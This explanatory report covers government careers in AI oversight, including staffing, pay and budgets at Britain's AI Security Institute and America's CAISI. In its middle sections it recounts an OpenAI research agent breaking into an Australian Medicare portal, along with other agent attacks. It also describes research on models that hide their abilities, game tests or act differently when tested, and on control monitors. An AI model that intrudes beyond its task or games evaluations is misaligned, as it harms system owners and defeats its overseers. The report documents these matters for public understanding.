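# Government careers in AI oversight: what public servants contribute, why the work is underfunded, and how prestige programmes recruit for it

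## What government staff do in overseeing AI, and how they are hired and paid

AI oversight is a government's work to find out what advanced AI systems can do, set rules for the companies that build them, and respond when one of them causes harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The staff are mainly civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay when the government changes. Several governments have created specialist bodies for this work. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

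None of these bodies can do much without staff who understand the technology, and the companies under oversight want to hire the same people.

### The jobs

Testing comes first because the other jobs depend on its results. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking tasks on an isolated network and count how many it completes, or spend days trying to talk it out of refusing to discuss pathogens. Companies run such tests on their own products, and university groups and charities write many of the tests in common use. Government evaluators have no product to sell, and some are cleared to read classified research. That clearance matters most for weapons, because a person without it can only partly judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would really help somebody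 make one. Unless a law compels access to a model, the company decides what to give government evaluators and when.

Writing standards and rules is slower work. A standard describes good practice in enough detail to check a company against it. Engineers from industry and universities write most technical standards, usually through private standards bodies, but only a legislature, or an official it has given the power, can make them binding. The official's skill is largely in writing definitions. If a rule requires companies to report a "serious incident", someone has to decide what counts as serious, and company lawyers will read that definition closely.

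Outsiders can do less in enforcement than in any other part of AI oversight. A private auditor can inspect a firm that agrees to it, and an injured customer can sue, but only a public authority can fine or prosecute a company. Fortune (2026) described how American and European powers differed after agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hijacked a German wiki. Two members of the US Congress had earlier asked the company whether it knew of incidents like its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them said that OpenAI had refused to answer, and no American law required it to disclose such incidents. The European Commission, however, had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Fortune, they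 have 15 days to do so, or two for the worst incidents. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Ministers also need advice, often within hours. Think tanks, academics and company lobbyists supply it, and some of their work is better than a department can produce. But an adviser inside government can read intelligence reports and cabinet papers, owes a duty to the public, and will still be there when the decision has to be carried out.

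Commercial security firms have many people who can respond to an incident by tracing the intrusion, closing the hole and restoring the system. Government agencies can also draw on secret sources and see attacks on many victims at once. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency also said that hackers targeting Australia and its allies had links to China, Russia and North Korea. Private firms can make similar accusations, but they seldom have intercepted communications to support them.

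The last job is negotiating with other states. Scholars and companies can provide much of an agreement's technical content, but only a government can sign one or promise to share its secrets. A diplomat negotiating a common format for incident reports has to know what a useful report contains, and so relies on colleagues who have tested models or handled a breach.

### The Medicare portal incident

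Australian government staff had to do most of these jobs at once in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, such as opening web pages and running code, without a person approving each one. The website, used mainly by researchers, provided statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Ministers described the damage as minor, and neither they nor OpenAI found any sign that the agent had read patients' records. The case is useful mainly because it is well documented. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

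OpenAI was testing the agent internally by having it research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later said the agent had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

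The public servants who could have acted that night were the security staff of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. They needed to know where an old system was weak and to spot an intruder whose visit had begun like any researcher's, but they missed the intrusion. The weakness was already known in general terms. In 2024 the national auditor judged the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. Weeks before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs issued a binding advisory telling agencies to patch and harden their systems and deal with ageing ones before spending money on frontier AI, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The portal was one of these ageing systems, but the responsible minister,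 Katy Gallagher, asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform only after the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. No Australian official knew about it for the next month, so none could act. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing reporting by Guardian Australia, relates that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person on 1 September and that the breach did not come up. Even an able adviser could not have briefed Marles on an event that only the company had seen. If a breach this small counted as serious, a deadline like the European one, which runs from discovery, would have required a report by 26 August, six days before the meeting.

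An email reporting a vulnerability reached Services Australia's mailbox for public security tip-offs at 2.42 in the morning on 10 September. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, the security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives a first warning. By Tuesday 15 September the team had confirmed the flaw, and Services Australia told the Signals Directorate the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

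These steps of confirming the vulnerability, fixing it and telling the specialists make sense for an ordinary report. In its email, OpenAI called the matter a security vulnerability but also stated that an OpenAI model had exploited it. The first person to read the email needed to recognise that the model's involvement made this a matter for the prime minister as well as the repair team. For that, an office that handles routine tip-offs needs staff with some knowledge of AI and an instruction about whom to call.

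The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 30 to tell the government, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Quicker officials could have shortened the delay by at most those nine days. A legal duty to report might have eliminated most of the 30, and better monitoring of the portal could in principle have eliminated nearly all 93. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

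By the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, the work had spread well beyond Services Australia. The Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation, which needed people who could reconstruct an agent's actions from server records. Albanese promised that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Lawyers had to work out whether anyone had committed an offence when a machine broke in while doing a lawful task, and whether to refer the matter to the police. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that ministers had raised these questions. Policy staff in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review with the cyber coordinator, the Signals Directorate,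 the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked them for recommendations on reporting thresholds, who should alert whom inside government, AI firms' obligations to the authorities during an incident, whether existing penalties deter, and how to strengthen government networks.

In October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon conceded OpenAI should have told the affected agencies much sooner, even with partial information. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. The hearing also showed how much the committee depended on its witness. When one member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its notification email, Kwon thought not but offered to check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported days later that staff had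 used AI for parts of the email and that people had reviewed the final text. That detail is trivial, but a committee that wants to test a company's account of what its model did will depend on the company in the same way unless someone on the public side can read the technical evidence.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, with breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. On reporting, however, the review recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese and the state leaders agreed on national AI laws, which the federal parliament is to pass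 early in 2027, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*. Until then existing law applies. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, if a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, is right.

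### How a government fills a post

A regulator needs staff who can check frontier models, but a government cannot hire an engineer just by agreeing on a salary and a starting date, as a company can. The rules differ between countries, but the hiring steps are much the same in Australia, Britain and the United States.

A legislature first grants an agency an appropriation, usually for one year, and managers can create posts only within it. They then write a job description, and the agency grades the job by its duties and responsibility. Most US federal office jobs fall under a scale of fifteen grades, with ten pay steps in each. Australia has six ordinary levels, two executive levels and a senior service above them.

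A job's grade sets its pay within a narrow range. A manager who wants a particular engineer can offer a higher step within the grade or argue for a higher grade, but high grades usually involve managing people, which the engineer may not want to do. The law also caps pay for each class of job. The manager therefore often knows the best possible offer before meeting any candidate, and so do competing companies, because governments publish their pay scales.

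Next the agency advertises the post, and a panel scores or ranks the applicants against published criteria. This step is central to the merit system, which was created because ministers and party managers in the nineteenth century handed out government jobs as favours. The Northcote–Trevelyan report, a British inquiry of 1854, recommended competitive examination instead, and the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. Ranking protects the public from patronage, but it takes time and can favour applicants who know how to write a government application over those who know the subject. Most systems allow exceptions. American agencies can use direct-hire authority to skip the usual rating and ranking where candidates are scarce, and British departments can make an appointment by exception, without fair and open competition.

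In the last step of hiring, officials vet the successful applicant by checking their identity and criminal record. For work with secret information, they also check finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A high clearance can take many months and is often closed to foreign citizens, which limits recruitment because AI researchers come from all over the world. Someone who joins from an AI company may also have to sell their shares in it or stay out of decisions that affect it.

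Career staff enter by this route, but not everyone does. Career posts are open-ended, so the people in them tend to remember how the last incident went. Political appointees owe their jobs to a president or minister and normally leave with that person. They run many American agencies, whereas in Britain and Australia they mostly advise ministers. Fixed-term staff have a contract with an end date. Americans often call such a job a tour of duty when both sides expect the person to leave after a year or two. A secondee works for the government for a while but remains an employee of a university, a company or another public body, and then goes back. Secondments bring in scarce knowledge quickly, but a secondee whose home employer is an AI developer may have divided loyalties.

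Recruiters can also try to change who applies. A prestige programme is a selective, named scheme that recruits people into public work and offers the honour of selection as part of the reward. The honour costs the government little and may remain valuable on a résumé for years, including with private employers. The programme may also reach people who would never look at government job adverts. It does not in itself provide a budget, raise a pay cap or shorten vetting, so its recruits still need a post and a legal way to be hired into it.

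### Overseeing AI and using it

Announcements about government "AI talent" can mislead, because most of the figures count people who use AI to deliver public services. For example, iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* describes Australia's plans for a chief AI officer in every agency, secure generative AI on every public servant's laptop, and a committee to review high-risk uses across the public service. Such a committee oversees the government's own use of AI, but it has no authority over OpenAI, and its members don't need to know how to test a frontier model for hacking ability.

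The two groups share many skills, and people move between them. Their duties differ, and their relations with the companies may differ too. Home Affairs had assessed products from the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic as suitable for official information, so the government was a potential customer of firms it now proposes to regulate. A data scientist who builds a chatbot for a benefits office may hold the same grade and job title as an evaluator who tries to make a new model misbehave before its release, and a headcount by job title would then count them together.

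## How the UK AI Security Institute was staffed and paid for

Britain started hiring AI researchers for oversight work in 2023, when the government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It wanted technical experts "in the heart of government", according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025.

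AISI is a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. Its employees are therefore civil servants, subject to the usual rules on hiring and pay unless someone with the authority grants an exception.

According to the AI Security Institute, more than 100 technical staff worked there by June 2026, alongside policy, operations and strategy teams. Several of its leaders had come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both Oxford professors, were research directors. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

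Irving had worked on AI for ten years and had never held a government job. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he joined the institute because he thought coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and under-resourced. He wrote that people often asked him about the decision because they were considering a similar move.

### Hiring by exception

AI companies normally take a candidate from application to onboarding in one week. AISI wanted the same candidates, and in 2024 it took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that protects merit-based hiring in the British civil service. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) is the main account of what they agreed.

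The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission make an exception to that competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment allows someone to take part in a government employment initiative. Exceptions are meant to be rare, and departments use them to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period.

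DSIT based its case on the needs of the civil service, arguing that the government had set AISI an urgent goal, so the team had to form and start work quickly, and that the roles required AI skills DSIT could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission accepted the case and tried out a new kind of approval, the class approval, which covers a type of job. AISI therefore did not need a separate approval each time it found a suitable engineer.

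The Commission attached conditions, which it calls guardrails. At first AISI could recruit only a small number of people, only into certain types of role, and only after a set assessment that included technical interviews and behavioural interviews, which ask candidates how they have acted in past situations. AISI had to report on how it used the approvals, and the Commission monitored whether it was meeting the conditions. When the reports satisfied the Commission, it let DSIT make more appointments by exception. The Commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations, which it does not name.

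Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had achieved this "not by lowering standards". That is plausible, since several rounds of technical interviews probably test an AI researcher better than a written application does. But the Commission and AISI designed the scheme together, and the Commission published no figures on how many people were hired or how long each hire took. It does publish the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which in practice means directors and their superiors. Most AISI researchers hold lower grades and would not appear on that list.

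AISI still advertises posts to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) advertises a post in its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable. It lists six stages, some or all of which applicants should expect: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Completing all six within a week would be hard. AISI has dropped some civil service habits, such as insisting on the standard interview format, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, what they did and the result. That format puts most AI researchers at a disadvantage because they have not practised it.

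AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules. Vetting is a harder obstacle, because the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. AISI can employ newly arrived researchers in jobs that don't need clearance, but they may be unable to discuss classified work with colleagues.

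Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that restrictive clearance rules could keep experts from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings. He also argued that two practices meant to make hiring fairer, standardised panels and name-blind recruitment, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' identities from the people who sift applications. In a small research field, a candidate's best evidence is often a well-known paper, and a recruiter cannot look it up without learning the candidate's name.

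### The pay

Faster hiring would have achieved little if AISI could offer only a normal civil service salary, so it kept that salary and added a second payment, the technical allowance. Staff receive both in their monthly pay and may spend the allowance as they like. The rates below come from the Model Transparency advert, which closed on 7 June 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
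|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |

The base salaries are close to what other officials earn. In London, £44,195 is about the pay of a senior executive officer, a middle-ranking official, and £71,525 is about the pay of a grade 6, the highest grade below the senior civil service. The allowance roughly doubles these sums, so a researcher can earn twice a middle-ranking official's salary without managing anyone. The government has a separate pay framework for its digital and data specialists, but AISI placed this job outside it, saying the work required deep expertise in frontier AI.

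Most recruits can expect to earn less than the top figure of £145,000. AISI expected to fill the Model Transparency post at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate, so a successful applicant would probably earn between £85,000 and £95,000.

AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, which is about £20,700 a year at level 7. If the whole £145,000 counted as salary, the contribution would be about £42,000, so paying half of the package as an allowance saves the government about £21,000 a year for each employee at that level.

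The allowance also offsets rises in base salary. In 2025 AISI advertised the same £145,000 at the top level, with £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. A year later the base salary had risen by £2,755 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. The change added about £800 to the yearly pension contribution but nothing to monthly pay, while prices and pay at the AI companies kept rising.

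Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than £145,000, and usually give them shares as well, so AISI has to offer things the companies cannot. In its adverts, AISI promises access to several companies' models before release, freedom to do research without pressure to make a product, and direct influence on how governments handle AI. People like Irving clearly value these things. Because AISI offered the money and the mission together, it is unclear from its record how many of them would have come without the allowance. Field experiments on public sector pay are better evidence on that question.

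### The budget

In its 2025 spending review, the government gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for its wider plan to develop and adopt AI. The £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Split evenly, AISI's share would be £60 million a year, but AISI puts its annual funding at £66 million, so it may be spending the money unevenly or receiving some from elsewhere. Either amount is large for such a body. Mint gives the equivalent American agency's budget as $10 million a year.

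Salaries probably take up a modest part of AISI's £66 million budget. If AISI paid 100 technical staff at the top rate, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.6 million a year, or a quarter of the budget. Employment taxes, non-technical staff and any further technical staff would add to that, but most technical staff earn less than the maximum. AISI also funds outside researchers and runs evaluations that use a great deal of computing power, for which it has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI could probably afford to pay its best researchers more than £145,000, so the limit appears to reflect what the government is willing to pay a civil servant.

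The government promised AISI another £120 million in the Budget of October 2026. In the months before, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers had already announced AI security measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The measures included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

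HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the £120 million would pay for testing new AI systems, research and the development of technical standards. It did not say how many years the money had to last, although it did for a smaller grant in the same package, £23 million over three years for a research institute on the economics of AI. The period matters for AISI's plans because £120 million would nearly double its present budget if spread over two years but add less than half if spread over four. A manager also needs to know when the money will run out before using it to create a permanent post.

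Other parts of the Budget will compete with AISI for some of the same specialists, or give them somewhere else in government to work:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for monitoring and medical countermeasures
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy
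- £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents

The first three and AISI's £120 million add up to the £415 million for AI security that techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, counted in its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) is the source for the agentic unit, and also lists £154 million for strengthening cyber defences, which may overlap with the other sums.

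TechUK had asked for more money for AISI in its submission before the Budget, and it welcomed the result. It called AISI a source of technical expertise and international influence. Companies seldom lobby for a larger regulator, but AISI cannot fine them or stop them from releasing a model, which makes their support easier to understand.

### From a model to the people who use the results

AISI tests models before and after companies release them. A developer first agrees to give AISI access, sometimes weeks before release. Evaluators then choose tests for the risks that concern them, such as help with cyberattacks or attempts to escape human control. They run many of these tests on Inspect, software that AISI built and gives away so that companies and universities can run comparable ones. The hardest part is often elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. A model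 may fail a task because the evaluator phrased it badly or gave it the wrong tools, and a more patient company or criminal might later get it to succeed.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem the Model Transparency team works on. The team has run exercises in which some researchers train a model to hide its abilities and others try to detect this. It also compares how well people can follow the written reasoning of different companies' models. If it finds that a model has been gaming tests, it can warn other evaluators not to accept reassuring results without further checks.

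AISI tested the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, to carry out cyberattacks, and reported publicly that the model was a clear advance on earlier ones. Success on a simulated network is only a rough guide to what would happen in a real one, where defenders may notice the attack and respond, but the results gave officials a measurement that did not come from the developer. The results received "wide pick-up" in the British government, other governments and the outside community, as Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), an essay about his time there.

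Irving was in a good position to see this, but he was also describing the work of his own institute. He named no decision that a minister or a company changed because of the Mythos results, and he said that much of AISI's influence was behind the scenes. He was more specific about the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. Within days of starting work in 2024, he helped with their wording to make sure the technical details were right. A mistake could have left the companies with promises that nobody could check.

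He also described a longer line of research on what AISI calls control, meaning ways to oversee an AI system and limit the harm it can do even if its aims differ from those of its users. When AISI began the work, no developer had such defences in place, so researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review their models' actions without delaying them, a kind of defence AISI's staff had already practised against. Irving did not claim that AISI caused the change, and the companies have their own safety researchers.

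Part of AISI's work is teaching other officials. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on what frontier models can do, and more than 400 civil servants have taken it. Although a course like this won't turn an official into an evaluator, it could help someone in an ordinary department recognise an email about a rogue agent as urgent, which Services Australia was slow to do.

Wallich also pointed out that testing tends to lag behind deployment, and that some risks appear only once companies and government agencies are using a system. Outside testing before release can also come too late, because a company can use a model internally for months before it gives an outside evaluator access. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was still in internal testing.

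### Voluntary access and borrowed staff

AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. If its evaluators find something dangerous, they can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish the result, but the developer decides what to do. Without a reporting duty like the European one, AISI depends on companies' goodwill even to learn about incidents.

Cooperation has some advantages over compulsion. AISI's researchers can study reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem, from several companies. They also review developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, before the companies decide on a release. An inspector with a warrant might get the model but no discussion with its developers. But AISI needs the same companies to cooperate again, and a company that resented a critical report could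 offer less access to its next model. AISI's managers must know this when they decide what to publish.

Irving argued that people find it easier to avoid risky actions when they have many safe and useful ones to choose from, and that governments can create more of these, for example by paying for research. His case for working in government rested on this rather than on legal powers. AISI's alignment team, which studied how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, ran a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project. Grants like these can widen the choice of safety methods, but they do not help much once a company has decided to release a model that AISI thinks unsafe.

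Hiring from the companies carries a different risk, because recruits may bring the companies' assumptions with them. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had better access to models and more computing power. After two years at AISI, he called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks safety teams in companies pursue too narrow a range of ideas. His change of mind suggests that people can lose an employer's assumptions after they leave.

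Staff may also return to AI companies, and an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has a reason to avoid offending it now. Individual departures from AISI are easier to trace than overall turnover, and the best-known ones in 2026 were not to the big AI companies. Irving left to start Sequent, an alignment research nonprofit, and several members of AISI's alignment team went with him. Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September, for personal reasons. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Wallich moved to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit. These people are senior or have written or spoken publicly about their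 work, so they may not be typical of the engineers who left.

The departures were still a serious loss for AISI. Of the four executives listed on its website in June 2026, two had left their full-time posts by November, and a third was the interim director. Irving gave family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Stanford and Sequent's main office are, so higher pay in London might not have kept him. AISI also competes for staff with well-funded charities. Sequent hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, more than AISI's annual budget, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage.

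Sequent's founders also said they did not join an AI company because they thought they might find serious obstacles to making advanced AI safe, and that it would be "easier to be loud from the outside". AISI's staff are outside the companies too, but as civil servants they need permission to speak out. Irving and Leung have both kept advisory roles at AISI, so it has not lost all of their knowledge.

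Hiring by exception makes turnover more likely, since exceptions bring in specialists for a fixed period. It also weakens the merit system's protection against patronage. AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together, and a manager who can hire quickly without open competition may favour former colleagues without meaning to. The Commission reduces this risk by requiring several interviews and regular reports. Outsiders could judge how well these requirements work if the Commission published, for each class approval, how many people applied, how many AISI hired and how many of those hired had worked with someone on the panel.

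## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: budget, staff and authority

The United States founded its own AI testing body in 2023, the same year as Britain. President Joe Biden's administration named it the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. President Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

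The first name change removed the word "safety", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI's daily work seems to have changed less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two unnamed people familiar with CAISI said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, is one of the main sources on CAISI's troubles in 2026. It argues for a stronger CAISI and discloses that most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also works on AI policy.

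### What CAISI does

CAISI tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that normally refuses questions about chemical weapons will then try to answer them, so evaluators can measure how accurate its answers are as well as how reliably it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

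CAISI also studies foreign models, whose developers have no agreement with it. It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026. The evaluations compared the models' abilities with those of American models and described security weaknesses that might matter to a business considering them.

CAISI's standards work is less visible. In February 2026 it began an AI agent initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. The initiative covers industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The identity research could help website owners find out which agent is visiting their site and who is responsible for it.

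CAISI's small staff has work besides overseeing AI companies. In March, the center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate the AI tools that agencies use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*).

### Posts, pay and job losses

NIST's budget includes CAISI's staff in a larger AI programme, which had 93 posts in 2026. According to Transformer, Britain's AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI employed a few dozen. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with their users' intentions.

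CAISI can use direct-hire authority, and NIST cited a severe shortage of candidates when it advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" on the Frontier Assessment team. The person hired would evaluate American and foreign models, track AI progress, build testing software and brief officials. Every applicant who meets the minimum requirements goes to the hiring manager, and veterans do not get the preference they would have in an ordinary competition.

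Other parts of the process are still the same as for an ordinary government job. NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé, which must show IT experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, as well as a year of specialised work in AI or software. A doctorate does not count towards the requirements. New staff must pass a drug test and disclose their finances within 30 days of starting, and again each year.

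The post is also less secure than a career job. NIST can extend the appointment to four years without another competition, and it may impose a one-year trial period. The job ends automatically after the trial unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest".

The advertised job is at one of two pay bands, ZP-IV or ZP-V. The best guide to their pay is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which requested 34 new posts at CAISI. Twenty were at ZP-IV, on an average of $143,913 a year, and ten were at ZP-V, on an average of $169,279. These are planning figures, so an actual offer could be higher or lower. The 30 posts included AI research scientists, evaluators and specialists in offensive hacking, and the other four were for an analyst and three support staff. AISI's top package of £145,000 is worth more than the ZP-V figure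 whenever a pound buys more than about $1.17.

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, was shrinking while CAISI tried to recruit. It had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office in January 2025, mainly through resignations and similar schemes, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The administration was also dismissing technologists elsewhere in government. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, CAISI's partner in the work on agents, had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Its director, Kevin Stine, said it was concentrating on fewer priorities. The manager of a programme that checks encryption products for the government said its queue would have been shorter without the losses.

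On paper, the administration protected AI work from the cuts. NIST's AI programme grew from 81 posts in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while its research account as a whole fell from 2,675 posts to 2,450. But a post in a budget table may be vacant, and AP reported that CAISI had also lost staff.

### Seven budget figures

Articles about CAISI put its budget anywhere from $10 million to $28 million, and its supporters in Congress often mention $100 million, but the figures refer to different things. The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

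| Amount | What it is | Has Congress granted it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's yearly appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| $11 million | NIST's starting figure for its 2027 request | Not as a separate sum |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Only the first $10 million |
| $20 million | The yearly limit for 2027–2032 in a House bill | No |
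| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | No |
| $100 million | The yearly limit in a withdrawn amendment to that bill | No |

CAISI received $10 million in each of three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. During that time, AI models became far more capable and CAISI took on work for other agencies. For 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million to CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on CAISI.

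Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their computer systems. AP left out the loan and wrote that the budget of AISI, the British institute, was about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

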